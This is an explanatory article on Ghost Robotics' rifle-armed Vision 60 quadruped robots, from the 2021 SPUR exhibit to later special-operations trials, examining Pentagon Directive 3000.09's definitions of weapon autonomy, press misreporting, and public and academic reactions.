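# Rifle-Armed Ghost Robotics Quadrupeds, from the 2021 SPUR Exhibit to US Special Operations Trials

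## The Vision 60 robot and the terms used for weapon control

The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot, a little bigger than most dogs, that the Philadelphia company Ghost Robotics makes for armed forces and police. The company and the military call it a Q-UGV, short for quadrupedal unmanned ground vehicle. It drew wide attention in October 2021, when it appeared at the annual conference of the Association of the United States Army with a remotely fired rifle, the SPUR, on its back. By 2024, Marine special operations forces were evaluating the same robot with the SENTRY, a weapon that finds targets by itself but needs a person's approval to fire. The Army was by then testing a third gun on the robot.

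Whether such a machine is an "autonomous weapon" depends on which of its functions are autonomous. Navigating around a parked truck without human help is quite different from finding a target without it. The US Defense Department has had a written policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012, Directive 3000.09, which makes these distinctions fairly carefully, but officers and reporters often misstate it.

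### The robot and its maker

*Philly’s Robot Dogs Are Here. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Steinberg, 2026), published in September 2026, gives the fullest recent description of the robot. It puts the price at around $160,000, the weight at 105 pounds (48 kg) and the height at 27 inches (69 cm). Each leg has three motors. The aluminum body has a flat top where users can attach equipment such as chemical sensors or an arm that turns doorknobs and doubles as a periscope. The robot has cameras, microphones, thermal sensing and a GPS receiver accurate to within five centimeters. A person at a safe distance watches the robot's video and steers it by radio through two antennas at its rear. These details describe the robot Ghost sold in 2026, and the one exhibited in 2021 may have differed.

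Avik De and Gavin Kenneally founded Ghost Robotics. They met as doctoral students in a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, according to 34th Street Magazine's *In the GRASP of Death*, and the basic technology came from the group of Daniel Koditschek, a Penn professor who studies how legged robots move. Kenneally is now chief executive. He was previously head of product and was responsible for the Vision 60's mechanical design, according to Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 156* (2026). Ghost's first contract came from Naval Special Warfare Command, the parent command of the Navy SEALs.

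Much of the robot's military work has involved no weapon. *All byte, no bark*, an undated Air Force article by Moorehead, describes a visit to Scott Air Force Base in Illinois during a one-year pilot program. The Agile Battle Lab, a unit of Air Combat Command, ran the evaluation and asked the base's security staff what they would improve. The robot streamed high-definition video and thermal images and could move at seven feet per second, a little under five miles an hour. One sergeant pictured it supplementing a bomb team or walking at the head of a foot patrol. Another wanted it in place of a human sentry because the Air Force can replace parts on a robot. He pictured it as a moving camera that a trained airman would control from an operations center.

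Police have used the robot more crudely. Kenneally told Steinberg that in August 2025, Pennsylvania State Police officers at a standoff with an armed suspect in Wilkes-Barre drove a Vision 60 around the house and rammed the back door with it, and that the distraction helped officers get in safely. People made all the decisions, including which door to hit.

### Walking by itself and aiming by itself

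Mobility autonomy is a robot's ability to walk, avoid obstacles or follow a route without anyone steering. A Vision 60 has a good deal of it if it can patrol an air base fence at night by following a stored route, stepping around obstacles and returning to its starting point on its own. If the same robot carried a gun, a camera and a radio link on its back, and only a guard in the operations center could turn the gun, choose a target and fire, it would have no targeting autonomy, because no software on it would search for, detect, track or select a target.

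Conversely, a soldier could steer every step by hand while software on the gun scans the scene and marks people in it. This hand-steered robot needs closer examination on the question of who decides to shoot, although the two would look much the same to an onlooker, who would probably find the one that walks by itself more alarming.

The word "autonomous" on its own does little to show whether a robot walks by itself or fires by itself. Moorehead called the Vision 60 an autonomous vehicle in the same article in which a sergeant imagined an airman controlling it from a distance. The two descriptions are consistent if "autonomous" refers to walking. But a reader who then sees a photograph of the same robot with a rifle may conclude that it also fires autonomously, which is false, or at least something nobody has shown.

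The current version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not apply to unarmed platforms, whether a person operates them remotely or they run by themselves. A patrol robot that carries only a camera therefore falls outside the policy, however well it walks on its own. Once someone mounts a weapon on it, the policy applies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the robot's category then depends on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on technical sophistication.

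### In, on and out of the loop

A remote weapon system, or remote weapon station, is a gun that a person aims and fires from a distance through cameras and a data link. The directive doesn't define this term, and the closest entry in its glossary is "remotely operated platform", which covers any vehicle "actively controlled by an operator who is not physically on the platform". Both terms mean that the operator is somewhere else, but they don't specify how much the software does. A remote weapon may have only a camera and a remote trigger, or it may include software that picks out human figures and keeps the gun aimed at them.

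Most people describe the division of labor between person and software with phrases about a loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until a person approves each engagement. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it does so with nobody in a position to intervene. If the operator does nothing, perhaps from distraction or because the picture has frozen, a weapon with a human in the loop doesn't fire, but one with a human on the loop does.

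The directive uses its own categories rather than the loop phrases, and the Congressional Research Service matches the two sets of terms. Under the 2023 version, a weapon system is autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator after someone has switched it on. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a type designed to let operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before it does unacceptable damage; this is the human on the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected, which roughly corresponds to the human in the loop.

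The semi-autonomous category is wider than the phrase suggests. Software may acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, rank the selected ones and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. The operator may also select a group of targets. The Department of Defense gives the example of a particular formation of enemy tanks, but it rules out a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. One human decision can therefore cover several targets and many shots. The category also includes homing missiles that find their way after launch to a target a person chose.

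The term "semi-autonomous" can also cover weapons with hardly any automation. Human Rights Watch (2023) gave remotely operated armed drones as an example. On that reading, the term covers both a plain remote-controlled rifle and a gun that finds targets itself but needs permission to fire, although their operators do very different jobs. The rifle's operator searches a video feed and decides whether something is a target, while the other gun's operator approves or rejects targets that software has found.

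The definitions depend on the operator "selecting" the target, but that term is imprecise. The 2012 glossary explained target selection as the determination that a target is to be engaged, while the 2023 glossary calls it the identification of a target for engagement. Yet a semi-autonomous weapon may identify potential targets by itself. If software draws a box around a man on a screen and the operator presses "yes", this would still naturally be read as the operator selecting him, because the operator decided to engage. But how much of a decision it was depends on what the operator could see, how long there was to look and how often the box is wrong, and the category doesn't account for any of these.

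### The 2012 and 2023 texts

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) was in force when the SPUR went on show in October 2021. The department described its May 2017 changes to the policy as administrative, consisting of new organizational titles and updated references. The 2023 version took effect on January 25 of that year, so it covered the 2024 trials.

The directive's definitions barely changed. "Human operator" became "operator", which the new glossary defines as a person, and "human-supervised" became "operator-supervised". The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, by Breaking Defense's count. It gained a flowchart, a working group and a set of ethical principles for AI, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The department's own news article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described the core as unchanged.

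That summary is fair, but a few of the smaller edits matter for an armed robot controlled by radio. The 2012 text required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they would not choose and attack targets that an authorized person had not already selected. The 2023 text does not include this sentence, which was meant for machines like a robot dog whose operator is out of sight.

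I think the loss to the text as a whole is smaller than it looks, because other provisions cover much of the same material.

A weapon that began to pick its own targets when the radio failed would have an autonomous mode, and the 2023 text requires senior review of any weapon with such a mode. Both versions also require weapons to be designed to break off an engagement, or get more input from an operator, if they cannot finish it as the commander intended. Senior officials could approve weapons that fell outside the 2012 rule.

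The directive controls autonomous weapons mainly through senior review. Under the 2023 text, three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt, though the Department of Defense wants officials to document why.

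Some supervised defensive weapons are also exempt from senior approval. In 2012 the exemption covered the defense of crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, but excluded weapons that select humans as targets. The 2023 version limits the exemption to "materiel targets", meaning equipment, and extends it to the defense of deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles. A supervised gun that protected a robot by shooting at incoming drones might qualify. A gun that selected people as targets would not qualify under either version. Neither version forbids such a gun, but it would need senior approval or a waiver from the deputy secretary of defense on grounds of urgent military need.

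The 2023 glossary defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". A unit trying out a robot has therefore not fielded it, although the policy still applies to a weapon under test. The trial alone does not show that anyone has given or even sought senior approval.

A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also put the deadline in early September. As of early December 2026, the January 2023 text is the latest known public version, though a newer one may exist. CSIS wants the new definition to cover the software that commands a drone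 or munition as well as the drone or munition itself. Under that definition, it would not matter whether a robot dog's targeting software ran on the gun, on the robot or on a server miles away.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known sentence requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The sentence is the same in both versions, except that "shall" became "will". The directive also sets out how officials may approve autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no further human input, so the sentence can't mean that a person must approve every shot, though many people read it that way.

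The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment here means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. It quotes a 2018 US government paper in which "appropriate" is "a flexible term" whose meaning can vary between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. A commander exercises such judgment by studying an area, concluding that only enemy vehicles are in it and releasing a weapon that attacks vehicles there. Whether that is enough judgment is open to question, and Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal concerns.

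The mistake also occurs within the military. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a person somewhere in the decision cycle to approve an attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes him and says he is "simply wrong."

Accounts of the Vision 60 repeat the error. 34th Street Magazine reported Kenneally's assurance that Ghost always complies with government rules, and wrongly added that those rules currently "prohibit weapons from firing with true autonomy". Kenneally himself said in the article that the robot's chain of command starts and ends with people. This may well be true, but it would also be true of a fully autonomous weapon, because a commander would have sent it out and would answer for it afterwards.

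A maker's statement that an armed robot complies with Pentagon policy is not evidence that a person approves each engagement, because the policy allows weapons with a human in the loop, on the loop or, with senior approval, out of the loop. A particular armed Vision 60 may be unable to fire without a person's consent because of its design, or the orders of the unit using it may forbid it. Either claim needs its own evidence. The distinction matters because orders can change faster than hardware, and a photograph cannot show which restriction applies. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict how they are used.

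### The evidence on the armed robots

Public knowledge of the armed Vision 60 comes from a trade-show exhibit, statements by companies and commands, official photographs with their captions, and contract records. Outside analysts have offered interpretations, and experiments on other systems show how people behave when they approve a machine's choices. Each source has limits. A photograph, for example, can show that a gun was on the robot but not what its software was doing. The Pentagon fills few of these gaps. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department cannot comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). A test report with error rates would be more useful than most of this material, but the directive requires only that testing be realistic, not that the results be published.

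## The SPUR rifle exhibit of October 2021

The earliest public evidence of an armed Vision 60 is a display at the Association of the United States Army's annual conference in Washington, D.C., on October 11–13, 2021. Ghost Robotics showed one of its robots there with a rifle pod called the SPUR (Special Purpose Unmanned Rifle) on its back. It appeared to be the first actual weapon on one of Ghost's robots, according to The War Zone's *Robot Dogs Now Have Assault Rifles Mounted On Their Backs*. Ghost had already shown versions with a bomb-disposal arm and with a disruptor, a shotgun-like device for disabling bombs, according to New Scientist's *US military may get a dog-like robot armed with a sniper rifle* (2021).

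Ghost built the robot, and SWORD Defense Systems, a rifle company in Sparks, Nevada, built the pod. Press reports also call the company SWORD International. In a press release on October 20, SWORD Defense (2021) described the SPUR as a series of remotely operated guns that armed forces could attach to aircraft, boats, ground vehicles or fixed positions. The rifle on the robot was the MOD 0 version. SWORD wrote that a user could attach and detach it quickly, so the same Vision 60 might carry a rifle one day and a gas sensor the next.

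Ghost announced the rifle on Twitter on October 11 with a photograph and the words "Latest lethality 6.5 #creedmoor sniper payload", and tagged US Special Operations Command. The tweet named the Washington show, but New Atlas' *Robot dogs don't look as cute with night-vision sniper rifles on board*, which reproduced the tweet, placed the display at a different conference, in Columbus, Georgia. Later that week SWORD called the robot "Warfighters best friend" on Instagram, according to Panorama.am's *Robot dog armed with sniper rifle unveiled in US* (2021), which relayed a Fox News report.

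Ghost's display text listed the robot's uses as reconnaissance and communications, perimeter security, bomb disposal, defense against chemical and nuclear hazards, and "lethality". Popular Science's *Ghost Robotics now makes a lethal robot dog* traced the word "lethality" to a Pentagon fashion that began under Defense Secretary James Mattis in 2017. Listing lethality was a change for Ghost. In a 2020 interview for Digital Trends' *Meet Ghost Robotics, the Boston Dynamics of combat bots*, Jiren Parikh, then its chief executive, said the company had "not heard once" of a government wanting its robots for weapons.

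### The published specifications

The cartridge is the best-attested detail because both companies named it as 6.5 mm Creedmoor, a round designed for long-range target shooting. The War Zone noted that Special Operations Command was then buying rifles and light machine guns in that caliber, which may be why Ghost tagged the command. According to SWORD's website, the SPUR could also use 7.62×51 mm, a standard NATO round. *A Glimpse Of The Future Of Warfare* (Gungho Cowboy, 2021) reproduced the website's description.

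The claimed range of 1,200 meters, about three-quarters of a mile, comes from the same website text, and SWORD repeated it in its release. The company's phrase was "precision fire out to 1200m". Neither source gave a target, a hit rate or test conditions. The number may describe what the rifle and ammunition can do from a solid rest. A rifle on a robot's back would need very precise aim, since an error of a tenth of a degree moves the shot by about two meters at that range.

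The War Zone attributed the robot's "impressive stabilization" to its four legs and cited a 2020 interview in which Parikh said the robot computes the forces on each leg 2,000 times a second. That helps explain why a Vision 60 stays on its feet when shoved. But Parikh wasn't talking about holding a barrel still, and a robot can stay upright while its back sways by far more than a tenth of a degree.

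New Atlas gave the weight as 17 pounds (7.7 kg) and the magazine capacity as ten rounds, citing the two companies. DroneDJ's *SPUR rifle app adds sniper fire to robot dog's bag of tricks* (2021) also attributed the ten-round figure to SWORD. Earlier, on the second day of the show, The War Zone wrote that it was still unclear how much ammunition the pod held or how hard it was to reload.

Accounts of the cameras differ. New Scientist mentioned day and night cameras. SlashGear's *Robotic Dogs Get Their Own Remote-Controlled Night Vision Sniper Rifle* gives the fullest list, with a thermal camera that has a resolution of 640 by 512 pixels and an 18-degree field of view, and a 30-power optical zoom. New Atlas described these as a single thermal camera with a zoom. A camera with a 30-power zoom wouldn't have a fixed 18-degree field of view, so the zoom probably belonged to a separate daylight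 camera.

If SlashGear's figures are right, they count against SPUR being usable as a sniper at night. At 1,200 meters an 18-degree view is about 380 meters wide, so each of the 640 pixels covers some 60 centimeters. A standing person would appear one pixel wide and three pixels tall. Unless the pod had some other night sensor, an operator could not have told a soldier from a civilian at that distance in the dark, and perhaps not a person from a deer. SWORD's range and its day-and-night cameras may both be real, but an operator may not be able to use the full range at night.

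### The product card that Ghost disowned

Some of the early coverage relied on a product card for the SPUR that circulated during the show. The card gave the 1,200-meter range and described how an operator could load and unload the gun remotely. Ghost then told The War Zone that it had not provided the card. The site's article originally attributed those details to Ghost but now attributes them to the card. BroBible's *‘Black Mirror’ IRL* still contains a passage copied from the earlier version.

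Other outlets kept the wrong attribution. The Defense Post's *Robot Dogs With Assault Rifles Unveiled at AUSA 2021 Convention* states that Ghost "disclosed" the range, and Popular Science writes that Ghost "promises" it. Ghost's denial concerned where the card came from, and The War Zone did not report that the company disputed any number on it. SWORD published the same range and functions under its own name, so the figures don't depend on the card. They are SWORD's claims about its own gun, and Ghost appears to endorse them largely because of the press coverage.

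### Chamber, fire, clear and safe

SWORD's website listed four actions that an operator could perform on the rifle remotely: chambering, clearing, safing and firing. Chambering moves a cartridge from the magazine into the barrel, after which the gun is ready to fire. Clearing empties the chamber, though SWORD also mentioned clearing malfunctions. Safing puts the weapon in a state in which it should not fire.

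A robot with a loaded rifle is dangerous to the people who send it out and collect it. The commands let the operator send the robot out with an empty chamber, chamber a round once it is away from its own side, and unload the rifle before anyone approaches to recover it.

All four commands operate the gun's mechanism, and none is for searching for, following or choosing a target. This fits a plain remote weapon system but isn't strong evidence of one, because a gun with target-finding software would need the same four commands.

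SWORD said little about how the rifle was aimed. The operator might have turned the robot's whole body to point it, or the pod might have moved on its mount. The War Zone noticed what looked like a sight on top of the pod and guessed that an operator would aim with a tablet app, since the Air Force had used one to control unarmed Ghost robots and watch their video. SWORD's release mentioned an "adaptive reticle", an aiming mark that adjusts in some way, but SWORD did not explain what it adjusts to. If it corrected for distance, software would have been helping the operator hit a target the operator had chosen.

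SWORD Defense said in its release that the SPUR requires a trained service member at a ground control station, connected by a wireless link whose encryption exceeds military standards. It also said that software and hardware safeties "restrict function without direct operator involvement".

The training requirement is a rule about users, and an army could change it. Encryption makes it hard for an enemy to read the robot's video or forge a command to fire, but it doesn't prevent jamming, a risk Popular Science had raised by the day before SWORD's release. The safeties bear most directly on whether the rifle could fire without a person, but SWORD didn't describe any of them. A physical block on the trigger would be more reassuring than code that someone could edit.

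SWORD also left out what the rifle does if the link fails while a round is in the chamber. It might make itself safe, or it might stay loaded until the signal returns. The Pentagon policy in force at the time had a rule about lost communications, but it concerned the choice of targets and would not have settled this question.

### Four statements on control

Within ten days of the show's opening, the two companies made four public statements about who controlled the machine.

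| Date (2021) | Statement | On the rifle | On the robot's movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week of October 11 | Ghost, to The War Zone | Entirely operator-controlled in its present form, with no autonomous capabilities | Nothing reported |
| October 14 | Parikh, to New Scientist | "fully controlled by a remote operator", with "no autonomy or AI" | Nothing reported |
| October 19 | Ghost, to Popular Science | Manually operated | Manually operated, with limited autonomy for avoiding obstacles and following waypoints |
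| October 20 | SWORD Defense, press release | Cannot act without a human in the loop | Nothing on steering |

The four statements agree about the rifle, but they are hardly independent. Three came from Ghost and the fourth from its partner, all while both companies were facing alarmed coverage. No outsider reported examining the system.

There is still a fairly good reason to believe them. Defense companies use trade shows to advertise what their products can do, and Ghost was willing to put "lethality" in its display text. SWORD boasted on its website about range, sensors and the future of unmanned weapons. If the SPUR had been able to recognize targets, SWORD would probably have advertised that too, but SlashGear noticed that the company didn't mention any autonomous function.

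Only the October 19 statement gives any detail about how the robot walks, and it is slightly confusing. A waypoint is a spot the operator marks on a map for the robot to walk to, and a robot that finds its own way there is not manually operated in the ordinary sense. Ghost presumably meant that a person always steers the robot or sets its route. Parikh's "no autonomy or AI" must therefore refer only to the rifle, which is how New Scientist presented it. The same article described Ghost's patrol robots as highly autonomous walkers.

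Those patrol robots also alerted a human operator when they met something unexpected, such as a possible intruder, New Scientist reported. The statements leave this out. Neumann's *Give a dog a gun* likewise described the four Vision 60s at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida as detecting anomalies autonomously. Neither company explained whether the robot on show had this software. If it did, the robot could have used its own cameras to flag a person for the operator to look at and perhaps shoot, even with no software in the rifle. Parikh's and SWORD's descriptions of the gun would still have been accurate.

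SWORD also linked having a human in the loop to "strict adherence" to US government policy, although the SPUR it described was more restricted than the policy required. An engineer with access to the pod could have checked the claim about its design.

### How some reports made the rifle autonomous

Most of the coverage correctly reported that the SPUR was not autonomous. DroneDJ wrote that it had no automated mode "for now" and that a person would have to steer a robot carrying it. New Atlas found no indication that the system would be autonomous, but expected that something like it eventually would be.

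Other coverage was less accurate. In *Welp, Now We Have Robo-Dogs With Sniper Rifles*, Mizokami (2021) opened by calling the robot and rifle "a new autonomous weapon system" and then explained that only a human could fire it. Mizokami reasoned that because the Vision 60 can operate autonomously and US policy forbids automatic attack, the machine could aim its rifle at a target and compute the shot but not take it. A gun with that targeting autonomy would be much closer to the SENTRY of 2024 than to anything Ghost or SWORD described in 2021. The mistake came from combining the robot's ability to walk autonomously with a misreading of the policy.

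The War Zone speculated that a future SPUR might use artificial intelligence to detect and "lock on" to threats, with an operator still approving the shot. It added that neither company had said such a feature was in the works. The Defense Post mistakenly presented this speculation as a feature of the exhibited rifle, apparently on the authority of The War Zone's publisher. It wrote that the rifle could have some autonomy because it "is based on artificial intelligence", which lets it detect and lock on to potential threats.

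BroBible called the robots "semi-autonomous" in its headline, which in everyday English suggests that the gun makes some of the decisions itself. The Pentagon uses the word more broadly, so the headline was arguably correct, but it was still likely to mislead almost all readers.

### Firing, sales and later mentions

The display established that SWORD and Ghost had mounted a rifle pod on a Vision 60. This was physically plausible, since 17 pounds is well under the 31-pound maximum load that Mizokami gave for the robot. Visitors could not learn from the display how accurately the rifle shoots, how often it jams, or how recoil affects the robot. None of the reports quoted here describes a shot fired from the robot at or before the show. SWORD claimed in the heading of its release that the technology was "proven" to increase the survivability of US service members, but the release doesn't mention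 any trial, unit or battle that proved it.

The evidence for a sale is also weak. Parikh told New Scientist that customers had chosen the robot for its ability to reach a good firing position over difficult ground, which might suggest that somebody had asked for the armed version, but the article named no customer. Tagging Special Operations Command in a tweet does not show that it was a customer, and New Atlas could not tell whether the system had buyers or was only a concept.

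Parikh, Ghost's chief executive, was more cautious in an interview published a few months after the show. By then Ghost had more than 20 national security customers, and most of them used the Vision 60 for reconnaissance, mapping, and detecting chemical and explosive hazards. He told Neumann that armed robots would mainly interest special forces and that "we're talking years by the time they get official approval". He added that no weapon was operable on Ghost's legged robots "today". He may have meant that no unit was using one, or that the exhibited rifle did not yet work on the robot.

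In February 2023, SWORD's president, Jeremy Elrod, said in *Killer robots take on critics in a major showdown over policing* (Carpenter, 2023) that the armed robot was for sale only to military clients and was "many, many years" from reaching the police, if it ever did. He said the company had wanted to "push the envelope a little bit" and start a conversation in the United States. Elrod mentioned no buyer, which may suggest that SWORD had not delivered any orders, though a secret contract could also explain the omission.

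News outlets do not seem to have reported any test or purchase of the SPUR since then. Either could still have happened, because reporters can miss a small order in contract records, and special operations units don't announce everything they try. A large order is less likely, because the armed services normally issue a formal requirement, an official statement of need, before buying equipment in quantity. In *Ghost Robotics unveils new robotic arm for UGV*, Roaten, who had interviewed Parikh's successor, Gavin Kenneally, reported that the US military still had no such requirement for four-legged robots of any kind, armed or unarmed, in December 2025.

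Vision 60s have apparently fired rifles. A 2023 Israeli television segment showed the robots shooting "wildly into the distance", according to 34th Street Magazine. The magazine did not identify the guns, so the footage can't be counted as a test of the SPUR. If the description is fair, it suggests that a rifle can fire from a Vision 60's back, but not very accurately.

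## Public reaction and the makers' replies

The photograph that Ghost Robotics tweeted from the Washington show in October 2021 alarmed people online and the professor who had trained the company's founders. Campaigners and rival robot makers later complained about Ghost's robots or about armed robots in general. Some critics feared that the rifle would one day fire by itself, while others objected even if a person fired it. The makers' usual answer, that a human was in full control, therefore addressed only some of the complaints.

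### Social media and the press

Many of the first reactions expressed shock or compared the robot to fiction. On October 13 Shiv Aroor tweeted "Remember that Black Mirror episode?", presumably meaning "Metalhead", in which robot dogs hunt people. The journalist Haley Britzky wrote that she had gasped. The blog Joe.My.God. collected several of these tweets, along with one from October 12 in which Felix Woessner called the machine "semi-autonomous". Within a day, then, the idea that the robot acted on its own was circulating with the picture.

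A reader who strongly supported gun rights objected to automated guns in a comment on *They're Putting Guns on Robot Dogs Now* (2021), posted on the technology site Slashdot. The reader mentioned flashbacks to RoboCop, a film in which a police robot malfunctions and kills a man. Popular Science described the robot's four-legged look as unsettling, but treated a rifle piloted by people "or worse, one that isn't" as the greater concern.

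Parikh was right that this was wrong as a description of the SPUR, but it was more accurate as a prediction. His answer, "no autonomy or AI", described the present, when people were mostly asking about the future. A buyer can swap the weapon on a Vision 60's back, so later weapons may have targeting software even though the SPUR did not. The SENTRY, which the Marines were evaluating by 2024, has it.

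Some commentators liked the idea. Hot Air's *Not to alarm you, but the robot dogs now have sniper rifles* (2021), a column on an American political site, argued that sending the robot into a dangerous spot first would greatly reduce the risk to troops, and that some enemies might run away. The columnist found Parikh's assurance about human control "something of a relief". SWORD's president, Jeremy Elrod, was still responding to the hostile coverage in 2023, telling Fortune's Jacob Carpenter that "we're not some kind of Bond villains over here".

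None of this measures public opinion, because people who are alarmed are more likely to post than people who are indifferent, and a tweet's reach depends on who shares it. In 2016, Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who they believed had shot five officers dead. According to Jacob Carpenter, the city's residents raised little fuss about it. The killing may have caused less local anger than a photograph of a robot that had shot nobody, although the circumstances were too different to push the comparison far.

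### Koditschek's letter and his later view

Daniel Koditschek had supervised the doctorates of both of Ghost's founders, who built on his laboratory's work. In November 2021 he published a letter to Parikh in which he told the company to remove mentions of him and his laboratory from its website and promotional material.

Action Network's *Petition to Shut Down Ghost Robotics* quotes the letter at some length. Ghost's "active partnership toward the creation of an armed quadruped" had provoked him. He wrote that his once proud connection to the company now affected his reputation, and that the partnership "corrupts the very aims and nature of robotics research". He argued that small legged machines are becoming agile and will eventually be everywhere, so putting guns on them crosses "a crucial ethical barrier". According to Billy Penn, a Philadelphia news site, he added that military technology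 often ends up with police forces, and that the law may not adequately limit how they use it.

In the letter, he also applied the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" to swarms of hundreds of armed machines that coordinate themselves, which are very different from one robot with a remotely fired rifle. 34th Street Magazine later misreported the phrase as his description of Ghost's robots.

Koditschek's unease predated the rifle. In May 2021, five months before the exhibit, his robotics laboratory and a Penn policy institute held a symposium on autonomous military systems. In *Penn GRASP Lab Initiative on Social Implications of Autonomous Military Systems*, Miracchi, Horowitz and Koditschek (2021) set out the next step, in which working groups of roboticists, lawyers, philosophers and others would draft ethical guidelines that the main professional body for engineers might adopt. Koditschek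 told 34th Street in 2026 that such efforts had gained less traction than he had hoped.

Ghost Robotics kept using Dan Koditschek's name, or stopped only briefly. In November 2022, it issued a statement about a patent suit that Boston Dynamics had brought against it. The statement, which RoboticsTomorrow published as *Ghost Robotics Response to Boston Dynamics Pending Litigation* (2022), described the company's technology as born of research under "the esteemed Prof. Dan Koditschek". Boston Dynamics was accusing Ghost of copying, so the academic pedigree was probably useful.

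By April 2026 he had softened. "I'm quite comfortable with the Ghost Robotics position," he told 34th Street. He compared Ghost to a car company, which can't direct what military laboratories do with its vehicles, and he declined to judge arms manufacturers. In the same interview he said the use of robots in warfare in general horrified him. He also said about 85 percent of his research funding over his career had come from the Defense Department, so he had never objected to military money as such.

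He mainly changed his view of the company's responsibility, and he seems to dislike the weapons as much as before. The comparison with car makers is only partly convincing, because Ghost did more than sell a robot that somebody else later armed. It put the rifle on its own display and advertised it. In about the spring of 2024, it also published a stylized video in which a Vision 60 quickly kills two armed fighters with an assault rifle, according to Poulson's *Philly weaponized robotics firm is in hiding*. The video is promotional and isn't evidence that such an attack ever happened, but a car company that advertised its pickup with a machine gun firing from the roof could hardly claim not to know what buyers might do.

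### The route to the police

Koditschek's worry about police forces involves a Pentagon program that gives surplus equipment to local departments. Since 1990, they have received items originally worth nearly $8 billion, Jacob Carpenter reported. Critics fear that the program will also supply armed robots. Michelle Madej, a spokeswoman for the agency that runs it, replied that the agency removes the weapons from every robot before shipping it.

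That reply addresses the gun but does not address the robot. Police can easily attach a weapon themselves, as the Dallas officers did during a standoff. Elrod said police use was many years off, but he also told Jacob Carpenter that when police agencies approach him about armed robots, he stresses the need for extensive training and detailed rules on the use of force, so some departments had been asking. Police in Pennsylvania have since received the unarmed Vision 60.

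Local politics stopped armed police robots in California. In November 2022, San Francisco's supervisors initially approved a policy that would have let police kill with robots as a last resort, but sent it back to committee after a week of protest and a letter from 51 organizations. After a similar outcry in Oakland, the police chief dropped the idea of a robot that fires shotgun rounds. Neither case involved Ghost or SWORD, and a promise from either company would have made no difference, since the San Francisco police already owned 12 working robots that could carry explosives.

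### Killing at a distance

An essay in The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics, argued that the danger of autonomous weapons is more that they make killing easy to ignore than that they will turn on us. It compared this to the way neatly wrapped supermarket meat lets shoppers forget the slaughterhouse. The essay correctly described the rifle-armed robot as remotely piloted. Its argument applies to remote weapons too, since the operator is elsewhere and runs little risk.

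Ghost treats the same distance as the purpose of arming the robots. Parikh said in 2021 that the company wanted government customers to be able to use the robot "to keep our people from getting hurt", and that if they needed to put a weapon on it, Ghost was happy for them to do so. His successor, Gavin Kenneally, gave 34th Street nearly the same answer in 2026, saying that supporting American and allied governments may mean putting weapons on the robots to keep service members out of harm's way.

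Both sides can be right, since a remote rifle could save soldiers' lives and also make commanders readier to order a shooting. Neither Parikh nor the essay offered any figures on how often either happens. The objection also applies to armed drones and to guns on tracked vehicles, but legs change where a robot can go. Zhu (2022) argued in work presented at a robotics conference that legged drones will operate in substantially different environments from flying ones and so need their own ethical guidelines. Ghost advertised this ability. *US military may get a dog-like robot armed with a sniper rifle* reported that the robot could climb stairs to reach a firing position while its operator stayed hidden. The moral question is more pressing for an armed robot that can enter someone's house than for one that has to stay on the road.

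Some opponents objected to Ghost's robots largely regardless of whether they carried guns. In 2024 a Philadelphia group called Shut Down Ghost Robotics demanded that Penn evict the company from a university-owned site, because the Israeli army was using Vision 60s in Gaza. Billy Penn wrote that spring that news reports did not indicate that those robots carried weapons. The army was using them to search buildings and tunnels, and apparently to help find militants whom soldiers then captured or killed. Keeping a human in control of firing, or even leaving the robot unarmed, would not satisfy a protester who objects to that use. Ghost's spokesperson, Michael Subhan, declined to comment on the protests. In January 2025 the company announced that it was leaving the site for another part of the city, The Daily Pennsylvanian (2025) reported. Ghost gave growth as the reason, though the move followed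 months of demonstrations. Poulson reported that the company then kept its new address secret.

### The pledge by six robot makers

On October 6, 2022, a year after the exhibit, six companies pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots. Axios first reported the pledge in *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022). The signatories were Boston Dynamics (which makes the dog-like robot Spot), Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree Robotics.

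In *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, published by Boston Dynamics, the companies pledge not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that makes them work, and say they "will not support others to do so". They also promise to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to look into technical features that could reduce the risk. They call on lawmakers to prohibit misuse and on everyone else in robotics to make similar promises.

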